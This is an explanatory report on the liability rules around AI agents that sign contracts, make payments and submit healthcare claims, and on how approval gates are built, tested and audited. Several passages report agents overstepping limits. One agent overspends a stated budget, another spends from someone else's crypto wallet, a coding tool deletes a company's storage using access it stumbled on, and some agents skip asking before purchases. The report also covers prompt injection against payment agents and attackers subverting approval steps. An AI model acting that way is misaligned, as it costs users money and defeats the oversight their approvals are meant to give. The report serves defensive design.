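According to UETA's comments, a person who clicks "I agree" has signed because they intended the click as a legally significant act. When an agent clicks, that intention has to come from the user's earlier instructions. "Book me the cheapest flight" clearly covers the ticket, but it is less clear that it covers a subscription that renews every year or a promise never to sue the airline.

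Under English law, Cripps' *Artificial Acceptance* explains, a seller must give customers a fair chance to see its terms, although they don't have to read them. It is still unclear whether showing the terms to a customer's AI is enough. US courts have usually rejected consumers' objections to one-sided standard terms in online shopping, but FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* suggests that these objections may be more likely to succeed when an AI agent accepted the terms.

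Courts will probably still enforce ordinary terms. Otherwise, shoppers who used agents would get better contracts than shoppers who clicked for themselves, and sellers would block agents. Challenges to unusual or harsh terms are more likely to succeed.

A user's private instructions are a weak defence against someone who never saw them. The organisers in Davos, for example, had a written sponsorship commitment from Heyneman's agent and could not have known what he had told it. No court ruled on the dispute, but the traditional rule of apparent authority would favour people in their position if the user's own conduct had made the agent look authorised.

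Hoffman and Bridget McCormack describe a harder case for businesses. A purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover certain losses its suppliers incur. On Monday, staff accept the deliveries and pay the invoices as usual. Under the doctrine of ratification, someone who knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorised deal adopts it, including terms they never read. The company would say it didn't know about the clause, and the suppliers would answer that it had avoided finding out. A company that discovers such a clause should therefore object before it pays another invoice.

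The law is also unsettled on when a user can pass the loss to the company behind the agent. Proskauer notes that the phrase "programming and use" is worded as if the programmer and the user want the same thing. A developer that has a commercial deal with a retailer might build an agent that favours that retailer. The terms of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did, and some required users to cover the developer's losses. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, but a user would have to sue to learn whether a court would do so in their case.

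A recent appeal decision fits the view of agents as tools. Wu (2026) reports in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that in August the Ninth Circuit lifted an order stopping Perplexity's browser agent from shopping on Amazon for its users. The judges reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers "with the help of" the agent. But the case was about a computer-hacking statute, not contracts, and the decision relied on the agent running on the user's own computer, while many agents run on their provider's servers.

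### When a bank must refund a payment

A buyer who is bound by a contract may still get the money back from a bank or card company. In the US, the chances depend on how the agent paid.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A large exception applies if the consumer gave that person the card, password or other means of access. The consumer is then responsible for that person's transfers, even those that exceed the permission given, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them.

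Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* applies the same rule to AI agents and calls the position between customers and banks "largely settled". In *AI Agents Can Move Money*, the lawyer Eliaszadeh disagrees, saying nobody knows how a standing instruction such as "keep purchases under $2,000" fits into Regulation E.

Goodwin is probably right about an agent that has its user's login and overspends. Eliaszadeh's doubt is more persuasive when a fraudster tricks the agent through prompt injection. Eliaszadeh suggests the law might treat this like the theft of a password, in which case the bank might have to refund most of the loss. If the law treats it as a payment by an agent the customer chose to trust, the customer could bear the whole loss.

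Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes payments by an agent that went beyond its instructions. The consumer can separately dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

Neither regulation requires a person to confirm each purchase, but a clear record that the user approved the purchase would make it very hard to call the payment unauthorised.

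Business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code from a device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally responsible for a payment even if nobody at the company authorised it.

Under Article 4A, refusing dual approval can leave a business liable for a fraudulent payment. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, had declined its bank's offer of a dual-approval system before criminals used an employee's login to send $440,000 to Cyprus in 2010. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company had to bear the loss, partly because it had declined that protection. A business that gives an AI agent sole control of its payments after refusing dual approval would be in a similar position.

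Article 4A also has an error rule similar to the first paragraph of section 10. If the bank and customer agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the customer followed it but the bank didn't, the bank may have to bear the loss from a duplicate payment, an excessive amount or a payment to the wrong recipient that the procedure would have caught.

These rules may change, though not because of AI agents. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026) announced a fast-track review of who bears losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. None of the other new projects it listed concerns AI agents.

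Card networks have moved faster than legislatures. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register with it, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records. As Goodwin describes them, Visa's rules don't require a human to approve every purchase. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. A platform that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it.

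### A purchase that arrives as ordered

In Proskauer's example, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a £250 pair from a British shop. Suppose the agent paid by credit card and the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

The American buyer's easiest remedy is the shop's returns policy. If the shop refuses the return, the contract probably stands, because the agent acted for the buyer, section 10(2) covers only the buyer's own errors, and the shop had no reason to think £250 was a mistake.

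The card company probably won't treat the charge as unauthorised, because the buyer gave the agent permission to shop. But a buyer who refuses the parcel might dispute the charge by arguing that they never accepted the goods. They lose that argument once they have worn the shoes. Goodwin warns that consumers have an incentive to claim they never accepted goods when they simply regret buying them. If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, even though it did nothing wrong. Large merchants can pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. A buyer who paid by debit card or bank transfer would have no equivalent right under Regulation E.

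The buyer has a fairly good argument against the remaining party, the agent's provider, because the agent broke an explicit limit, although the terms of service may say that the provider isn't responsible. In Goodwin's harder example, the agent books a flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger would have to argue that a usable connection was too obvious a condition to need stating.

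A confirmation screen would change both cases. If the buyer had seen "£250" and clicked "approve", they would have almost no claim against the provider. If the passenger had approved the flight, the result might depend on whether the screen showed the connection time. Goodwin recommends pausing for approval when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual, and Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* suggests human review of high-value payments. Both firms advise payment companies, so it makes sense that they recommend a step that helps users avoid mistakes and providers defend themselves.

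### Europe and the United Kingdom

A British or EU consumer would have less trouble with the shoes. Consumers there can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether the mistake was theirs or their agent's, though they may have to pay for the return. The exceptions include flights, hotel bookings for specific dates and custom-made goods.

European payment law also comes closer to requiring confirmation. For many electronic payments, the bank must authenticate the customer, and for remote payments it must tie the approval to the amount and payee. Exemptions include some for small payments and for payments that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement. Customers who agreed to such merchant-started payments without knowing the exact amount can generally claim a refund within eight weeks if the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected.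 This refund right is useful to anyone who has given an agent broad permission to spend.

Remedies in the UK still depend on the method of payment. People who pay by bank transfer or debit card must try to recover money they have already handed over, while credit card companies commonly suspend or reverse a disputed charge (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

The same article warns of a gap in fraud protection. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. If criminals deceive the customer's agent instead, the loss could go uncovered by payment law, consumer protection and product liability. A consumer whose agent paid a fraudster might then be worse off than one who was tricked into making the payment themselves.

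Neither the EU nor the UK has a contract statute written for AI agents. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) note in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* that the European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legislation, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Their own draft covers contracts between businesses. Neither text is law, though legislators and companies may borrow from them.

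### Healthcare claims and the meaning of "knowingly"

Repaying the money late doesn't end the matter for a healthcare provider, as Continuum found. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to a federal programme can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim. If a coding tool overbilled Medicare by $40 on each of 1,000 visits, the triple damages would be $120,000, but the penalties could exceed $14 million. Settlements are usually far below the maximum, but the risk of owing it gives providers a strong reason to settle.

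A provider acts "knowingly" under this law if it actually knows that a claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The false statement must also be material, meaning important to the decision to pay.

In 2023 the Supreme Court held in a case against SuperValu, a grocery and pharmacy company, that courts should look at what the defendant believed when it submitted the claims. A lawyer's later explanation of why the billing could have seemed reasonable doesn't help a company that thought at the time the billing was wrong. The law firm McGuireWoods applies this to AI billing tools, saying a case is likely to depend on what the provider knew about the tool, what warnings it received and what it did about them.

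AI tools can leave a lot of evidence, including audit trails, confidence scores, exception reports and records of staff overriding the software, according to McGuireWoods. Some systems let users suppress warnings or skip the queue of doubtful claims to work faster, and the log may show who did it. A high rate of "clean" claims, which vendors advertise at more than 98%, is a poor defence because it shows only that insurers accepted the claims without asking for corrections. Vohra's software, for example, allegedly produced claims that matched its notes perfectly.

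Providers also can't hand responsibility to the vendor. Many vendor contracts make the provider solely responsible for complying with the law, and some require it to cover the vendor's losses. McGuireWoods expects prosecutors to use such clauses as proof that the provider knew it was responsible for checking claims.

Federal law does not require a person to approve each Medicare claim. When electronic billers enrol, they promise that their later claims will be accurate and accept responsibility for claims their employees or agents submit. An AI agent can therefore send thousands of claims under a promise someone signed years earlier.

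Even after it is paid, a provider can violate the False Claims Act by knowingly keeping an overpayment beyond the 60-day limit. In the Continuum case, the judge ruled that the period began when the hospitals were put on notice of possible overpayments, not when they had finished calculating them. Medicare changed its own rule in January 2025, and the 60 days now start when the provider knows of an overpayment, deliberately ignores it or recklessly disregards it. A good-faith investigation can pause the deadline for up to 180 days.

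A working confirmation gate can therefore create a duty to review past claims. Suppose a biller rejects 30 claims in one morning because the agent added the same unsupported diagnosis to all of them. The provider now has good reason to suspect the claims it sent last month. If it corrects only the new claims, the biller's rejections will be the best evidence against the provider.

### Does a nominal sign-off help?

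Human approval protects a provider only to the extent that it shows the provider honestly tried to submit accurate claims. It would help to show that the approver had the clinical note, had time to read it and sometimes rejected claims. Regular audits of approved claims would also help, particularly if the provider acted on the results.

Suppose instead that one biller approves 1,000 claims an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and never rejects any. An audit later finds that 800 of 10,000 approved claims (8%) lacked support in the record. For each of those claims, the provider could show who approved it and when. A prosecutor would argue that the provider knew the claims needed checking, since it had created a job to check them, and then made the checking impossible. That wouldn't automatically prove reckless disregard, but the provider would have trouble explaining it, especially if the biller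 had complained about the workload.

Removing the biller wouldn't make the provider safer, because submitting AI-generated claims with no oversight could look just as reckless. Having the biller carefully read a random sample of 50 claims would be better than having them click through all 1,000. The sample wouldn't catch every wrong claim, but the provider could use it to estimate the error rate and could describe its checks truthfully.

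A hasty sign-off can be used as evidence against the company that relies on it. Patients sued the insurer Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that its doctors had rejected claims in batches after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The patients cite that speed as evidence that no doctor really reviewed their cases. Cigna disputes their account of its process. Courts have also been strict with lawyers who signed documents containing citations invented by AI.

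Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional, not an AI tool alone, make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. No equivalent federal rule requires a clinician to approve the codes on a Medicare claim before a provider submits it.

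## How does a sound confirmation gate work?

A sound confirmation gate shows a person the exact transaction the software is about to carry out, and prevents it from carrying out any other. Citibank's procedure did neither in 2020. Its final warning left out the amount, and the approvers had agreed to a description that didn't match the payment.

### One payment in seven steps

Suppose an AI agent at a small building firm prepares a payment of £4,180 to a timber supplier for invoice 2207, and the owner has to approve it.

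| Step | What happens | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | The agent saves a proposal with the supplier, amount and invoice number | The owner has only a chat message to approve, with nothing fixed to compare the payment with |
| 2. Check | Ordinary code compares the payee and amount with the firm's records and looks for an earlier payment | The firm pays the invoice twice, or pays an account that isn't the supplier's |
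| 3. Display | A trusted display, meaning a screen outside the agent's control, shows the saved transaction | The owner approves the agent's description of a different payment |
| 4. Approve | The owner approves or rejects the payment | The agent's mistakes go straight to the bank |
| 5. Tie | The software ties the approval to that exact transaction | Approval for £4,180 releases £41,800 |
| 6. Execute | A separate component, which alone holds the bank login, pays once | The agent pays without asking, or a retry pays twice |
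| 7. Record | The software stores what the owner saw and decided, and what the bank did | Nobody can establish whether the agent, the owner or the software made a mistake |

The proposal should identify the supplier by its entry in the firm's supplier list, so that software can look up the account number. A language model that retypes the number may get a digit wrong. For this reason, a Mastercard-led project described in *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) kept card details in program variables, and the payment software read them from there rather than from model-generated text. The project used only simulated payments, and the method can't help if the stored details are wrong.

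Ordinary code should run the checks because it applies the same rule every time. It can confirm that the account number is the one on file, that the amount and currency match the invoice, and that nobody has already paid invoice 2207. It should also search payments still waiting for approval, since two agents might propose paying the same invoice. If the supplier's account number changed recently, someone should phone the supplier on a number the firm already had.

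Software can't check whether the timber arrived or was the right grade, but the owner may know. If software has already compared the account numbers, the owner can spend their time on those questions.

The confirmation screen should take its figures from the saved proposal that the paying component will use. The agent can add a comment, such as "includes delivery", as long as the screen labels it as the agent's and keeps it apart from the figures. Attackers have found ways to subvert approval steps, so the agent must not be able to change what the screen shows or press its buttons. These measures don't ensure that the owner reads the screen carefully.

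### When nobody answers or something changes

If the owner doesn't respond by the deadline, the payment should not go out. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate that treats a timeout as a refusal. Metere works for Enclawed, which has its own software for supervising agents, but the choice is sensible regardless. If silence counted as approval, every payment the agent proposed while the owner was on a long flight would go out without review.

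Refusing a payment also carries risks, because the supplier may charge a late fee or stop deliveries. The gate can reduce these risks by sending a reminder or passing the request to a named deputy.

An approval should also expire. If the owner approves the payment on Monday but a fault delays it until Friday, by then somebody may have paid the supplier by hand or discovered that half the boards are rotten.

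The gate handles an edit differently depending on who made it. If the agent adds a £95 delivery charge after the owner has approved, the approval lapses, the checks run again and the owner sees the new total. If the owner lowers the amount to £4,000 on the trusted display because some boards arrived damaged, the software can save and recheck the new version, then accept the owner's approval of it. The owner doesn't need to go back to the agent, but the bank must receive the last figure shown on the screen.

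Software can enforce this with a hash, a short code calculated from the payment details. Changing even one digit of the amount changes the hash. The software stores the hash with the approval, recalculates it just before paying, and stops the payment if the two hashes differ.

### Keeping the bank login away from the agent

An agent that has the firm's bank login can bypass the gate. The research model that spent from someone else's crypto wallet and the coding tool that deleted PocketOS's storage both used access they had come across while stuck. A separate component should therefore hold the login and refuse any payment without a valid, unused approval.

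That component also has to avoid paying twice. Suppose it sends the £4,180 instruction and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may already have made the payment, so if the component tries again, the supplier could receive £8,360. The usual remedy is to send the same unique reference with both attempts, so the bank can recognise the second as a repeat. If the bank doesn't support this, the component should check the status of the first payment before retrying.

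Afterwards, the firm should compare its record with the bank statement. Metere proposes a strict version of this check, in which every change in the outside world must match an action that the gate approved and executed, and every such action must match a change. In 27,000 simulated runs involving computer files rather than payments, most with a planted fault, the check found every fault and raised no false alarms.

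Metere acknowledges that the check compares the type of action and its target but not the content. A payment of £41,800 to the right supplier would pass even if the owner had approved £4,180. A firm that adapts the check for payments must also compare the amounts, as Citibank's staff did when they found the Revlon error the next morning.

### The European rule on approval codes

European banks already have to tie many approvals to a particular payment, a requirement called dynamic linking. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* requires it when a customer makes a remote electronic payment that needs strong authentication, such as a password combined with a code from a phone.

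The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. It must then generate an authentication code specific to both, which becomes invalid if either changes. If a tenant approves a €500 payment to a landlord and a malicious program then changes the amount to €5,000 or substitutes another account, the code no longer matches and the bank must refuse the payment.

Banks can choose the technology. The regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code doesn't have to be calculated on the customer's own device.

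This is useful for agents because the bank can show the payment in its own app, which the agent doesn't control.

Dynamic linking doesn't cover what the customer is buying. If the agent orders the wrong timber from the right supplier for £4,180, the code is still valid. Dynamic linking doesn't prevent duplicate payments either, since a customer can approve two identical payments and get a valid code for each.

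Batches are another weak point. According to the question in the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. A code tied only to those would still match if a fault swapped two suppliers' amounts, because the total and the payees would stay the same. A company that approves batches like Coupa's, which average 171 payments, should calculate its hash from every line.

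### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A bank usually knows the amount and payee but not what is in the shopping basket. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that shops, payment companies and agent developers can adopt, covers the basket as well.

Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the company was giving the protocol to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The alliance is using it as one starting point for its own specifications, so the details may change.

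The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work between five roles.

| Role | Job | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the order and makes the purchase | Yes, this is the expected arrangement |
| Merchant | Sets the price and completes the order | Yes |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, as a digital wallet does | Yes |
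| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent | No |

"Trusted surface" is AP2's term for a trusted display. The display must run on deterministic code, because a language model could misstate the price through an ordinary error or after reading a malicious web page. The other roles may use a language model to communicate, but they must also run their checks in deterministic code.

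A user authorises an agent through mandates, which are signed records of what the agent may buy or pay. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. Other people can use it to check which key signed a document and whether the document has changed since.

Suppose a user who is present asks for hiking boots, and the agent finds a pair for $140. The merchant signs the final order. The trusted surface then shows the user the order and the payment, confirms the user's identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and produces two signed mandates. The checkout mandate is the merchant's proof that the agent may buy these boots, and the payment mandate is the payment companies' proof that the agent may pay for this order. Both contain a hash of the same order, so nobody can attach the payment to a different one.

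The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token that replaces the real card details. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current basket before charging. If the price has risen to $160 since the user approved, the hashes differ and the merchant must refuse the sale.

In the second mode, the user approves standing limits in advance and is absent at the time of purchase. The agent later signs for a specific order with its own key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The merchant and the payment companies receive both the user's limits and the agent's order, and must check that the order complies.

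Code can easily check a limit of $1,000, but a request for tickets "near the main stage" is harder to check. Version 0.2's checkout limits are a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities, so the agent has to turn the user's wish into particular tickets, and it may choose badly. The agent must repeat its understanding to the user before the user leaves. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can also call the user back to confirm the purchase.

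AP2 recommends that advance permission expire as soon as practical, and a sample permission in its documentation lasts one hour. The agent must not use the same permission for a second order unless it has received a rejection for the first. Without that rule, it could buy the tickets from two sellers. A cautious credential provider would enforce the rule too, since otherwise the user relies on the agent to obey it.

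### What a signed mandate proves

If all the signatures and hashes match, AP2 treats the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". When the user was present, they show that the holder of a particular key signed a particular order and that the order hasn't changed. For purchases made in the user's absence, they show that the purchase fell within the mandate's limits.

A mandate can't show that the user read or understood the order, or that the order was what they originally wanted. Suppose the user asked for waterproof boots and the agent chose a pair that isn't waterproof. If the user approved the order without noticing, every signature would still be valid. The mandate might even make a refund harder to get, since the merchant could present it as proof of consent.

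Limits in a mandate would have helped the shopper in Proskauer's example, whose agent spent far more than $100 on running shoes after being told to stay under that amount. If the agent had copied the $100 limit into the payment mandate, the credential provider would have had to refuse the payment. An agent that misunderstood the limit might have copied it wrongly, but the user could have spotted the mistake on the trusted surface.

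Who holds the signing key also matters. AP2 lets one company perform several or all of its five roles, and in one variant the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the user's. The mandate is then the provider's statement that the user approved. That statement may be true, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and that provider.

The mandate also does not determine who pays for a mistake. The specification leaves dispute procedures to others, so liability still depends on the contract, the card network's rules and the law.

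### Guarded Commits

AP2 is for purchases, but a company may want a gate in front of other actions too, such as publishing a document or changing its software. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a general design for actions that are hard to reverse. As in the timber example, only one component holds the credential for the final action. It acts only if four conditions hold:

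1. The action passed through the right approval step on the route it took. If a firm has separate routes for ordinary and urgent payments, approval on the ordinary route doesn't cover a payment that went through the urgent one. The software records the route, because a language model's account of it could be wrong.
2. The decision was made under the same version of the company's rules, and with the same earlier decisions on file, as when the transaction began. If the firm changes its approval rules halfway through, an approval under the new rules can't release the old transaction.
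3. The action is exactly the one the approver accepted. If the approver edited it, the software must execute the edited version, and any later change voids the approval.
4. If an earlier decision or an automatic rule takes the place of a new approval, it must really apply. For an earlier decision, the circumstances must match and the original approver's authority must still be valid. The software must also make a new record that points back to the original.

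The second condition matters in a large company, though it may look fussy for a firm with one owner. A large company's rules about who may approve what can change while hundreds of transactions are waiting, and an auditor will later need to know which rules applied to each.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying 271,035 recorded cases. Of these, 236,532 were translations of Wikipedia articles, 33,056 were software changes proposed by AI agents and 1,447 came from a writing assistant. None were payments, contracts or healthcare claims, and nobody used the design in live work.

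The replay reproduced the stored hash in all 252,386 cases where a hash could be checked, so the records can be rebuilt accurately. In a separate test of 999 invented workflow plans, the software accepted the sound ones and rejected those with a missing or misplaced approval step. Neither test involved an agent trying to get round the gate. The design's resistance to such an agent depends largely on whether a company keeps the credential out of the agent's reach, which Bindschaedler and colleagues leave to whoever installs the gate. They note that several popular coding agents can reach the user's own credentials.

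The most informative result on the fourth condition came from simulating a rule that let short, apparently low-risk translations skip human review. People had made a different decision in roughly 63% of the extra cases the rule let through. Some of these disagreements may have been about style, since the researchers could classify only a small share of them. Still, the records let the researchers trace the problem to that one rule. A finance department that exempts "routine" invoices from approval would want to be able to do the same.

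The design assumes one decision-maker at each gate, so it doesn't account for the dual approval some businesses rely on. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a way to extend it to several decision-makers, but they didn't test it.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a consumer version of the gate, on 13 November 2026. OpenAI describes it in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) as the first wallet to both keep card details from agents and require a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is initially available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US through OpenAI's agents, called "dots".

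The user enters a card only once. When the agent is ready to buy something, it must wait for the user to review the order, the full price and the choice of card, and then approve the purchase with a fingerprint, Face ID or something similar. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

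The card network issues a payment token only after that. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token, and the charge appears on the real card. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card number, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*.

The order of these steps is the wallet's main strength. OpenAI found in tests that agents sometimes fail to ask before a purchase. With this wallet, an agent that doesn't ask has no token and can't pay. The protection applies only to purchases through the wallet, so it wouldn't stop an agent from using a card the user already saved in a shop account.

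Neither Constantin nor Pogorelec reports whether a token works only at the approved shop and for the approved total. A token limited to one $140 charge at one shop would enforce the user's decision. If the token allowed a larger charge, the user would have to notice it on the card statement and dispute it.

Some purchases will fail after the user approves them. OpenAI warns that shops' fraud filters may decline or cancel legitimate orders from agents, and some companies block agents deliberately. After a failure, the agent might find the same item elsewhere for a few dollars more. That is a new purchase with a different payee, so it should need a new approval.

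OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The wallet would then work more like AP2's second mode, and its safety would depend on how well users set those limits.

### A batch of healthcare claims

A claims gate has to catch both errors in single claims and systematic errors, so it works at two levels. The gate described here adapts the supplier payment example to a clinic that sends 200 claims a day.

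Ordinary software should first reject duplicates, claims for dates when the patient had no cover, and bills to the wrong payer, such as Continuum's second bills to Medicaid. For each remaining claim, the screen should show the proposed billing code beside the passage in the clinical note that supports it. The software should copy that passage directly from the signed note, because a language model might paraphrase it too generously or quote a sentence that isn't there. Showing the next cheaper billing code as well would make upcoding easier to spot.

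If one program writes both the note and the code, as Vohra's software allegedly did, the doctor should enter the procedure before seeing the program's proposed code. A doctor who first sees "surgical debridement" on the screen may simply agree with it.

The second level is a summary of the whole batch. Suppose the clinic normally bills 40% of its visits at a higher code, but today the agent has used that code for 75% of them. In a batch of 200 claims, that is 70 extra claims at the higher code. If each pays $40 more, the extra $2,800 could easily go unnoticed in a day's total of $30,000. A jump from 40% to 75% is much harder to miss, so the summary should show the mix of codes next to the figures for previous months. The clinic may just have had an unusual day, and reading ten of the notes would probably show whether it did.

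A named person should then certify the batch, someone who can judge whether a note supports a code and who has the authority to hold the batch back. The software should store that person's name with the version of each claim they saw. If the agent changes a code or adds a claim afterwards, the certification lapses. As with supplier payments, the hash has to cover every claim, because the total could stay the same if two patients' codes were swapped.

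If the certifier rejects one claim for a wrong date, the clinic can send the other 199, but if the agent misread a common phrase in the notes, the clinic should hold every claim whose notes contain it.

Reading 200 claims at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, and few people would stay attentive that long. A clinic that doesn't have the time should record which claims somebody read in full and which it submitted based only on the summary. Otherwise, people could take the certifier's name as a sign of a more thorough check than anyone made.

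Approval before submission doesn't catch claims that become wrong later, as happened at Walgreens. The clinic's software should therefore also keep comparing paid claims with what patients received, and propose a correction when they differ.

### A contract

Just as someone approving a payment should see the amount and payee, someone signing a contract should see the complete final text, with every change marked since the version they or their lawyer last reviewed. Ordinary software can mark these changes. An agent's summary is helpful for a 60-page agreement, but it may leave out a crucial clause, such as the promise to cover suppliers' losses in Hoffman and McCormack's example.

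Many contracts also include terms by reference, often through a link to a page on the supplier's website, which the supplier can edit after the contract is signed. The software should save a copy of the linked terms and include it in the comparison and the hash. If the other side then changes any of the text, even to correct a spelling mistake, the signatory has to approve it again.

The gate should also check whether the person has authority to sign. Suppose a department manager may sign contracts worth up to £25,000, and an agent presents a software subscription at £2,000 a month with a minimum term of 36 months. The monthly price is well below the limit, but the total commitment is £72,000, so the contract needs a director's signature. Code can calculate the total once someone has entered the price and term correctly. The screen should show the full £72,000 and the renewal and cancellation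 dates.

The agent shouldn't have the login for the company's electronic signature service. But it can also commit the company by clicking "I agree" on a website or accepting an offer by email, so messages that make or accept an offer need the same approval as a signature. Software won't always recognise such messages, so a cautious firm might have a person approve every message the agent sends to a supplier about price or terms.

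Timeouts need special care when a contract renews automatically. If nobody approves a new contract, the firm doesn't sign it, but if nobody acts on an automatic renewal, the firm is committed for another year. The agent should therefore ask about renewal well before the cancellation deadline, and the request should go to a second person if the first doesn't answer.

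## Do people catch errors when asked to approve?

People can approve a payment without reading the payee and amount, even when the confirmation screen shows both correctly. In an Anthropic test of more than 1,000 people, participants refused only about one in seven dangerous commands that an AI agent asked them to approve. People did better in some other experiments, especially where errors were common and the screen described each action in plain words. None of these experiments used business payments, so nobody knows how often an approver would catch a wrong supplier or amount.

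### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer decides instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%).

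| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

*Dangerous commands in the study. Anthropic reported the 800, the 6 and the totals for blocked commands; the rest follow by subtraction.*

Having a person check whatever the reviewer let through would have added very little in this study. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, so the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

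Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, so part of the drop could reflect people who click quickly and therefore see more prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

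In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts to approve a single command. Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfectly careful person would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. The 39% rejection rate for whole plans is more informative. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the rate doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but it does suggest that they read plans more closely than single commands.

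The 13.6% figure may not apply to payments. The tasks were coding, and judging a command is harder than comparing an amount with an invoice. Unlike a business owner, the testers weren't risking their own money or work. Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. It doesn't report how many safe commands the reviewer blocked in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

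Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them and found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who use auto mode may give the agent different work.

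Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on, even though people in the study missed 86% of dangerous commands. This advice makes sense if an engineer checking one important change is much more careful than a tester clicking through dozens of small ones. That is probably true, but Anthropic gives no figures for careful review.

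### What an automated reviewer misses

An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports worse results for the reviewer. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, so its catch rate didn't come from blocking everything.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had given permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A finance agent's reviewer could similarly mistake "settle up with the timber supplier" for permission to pay an invoice that the owner meant to dispute.

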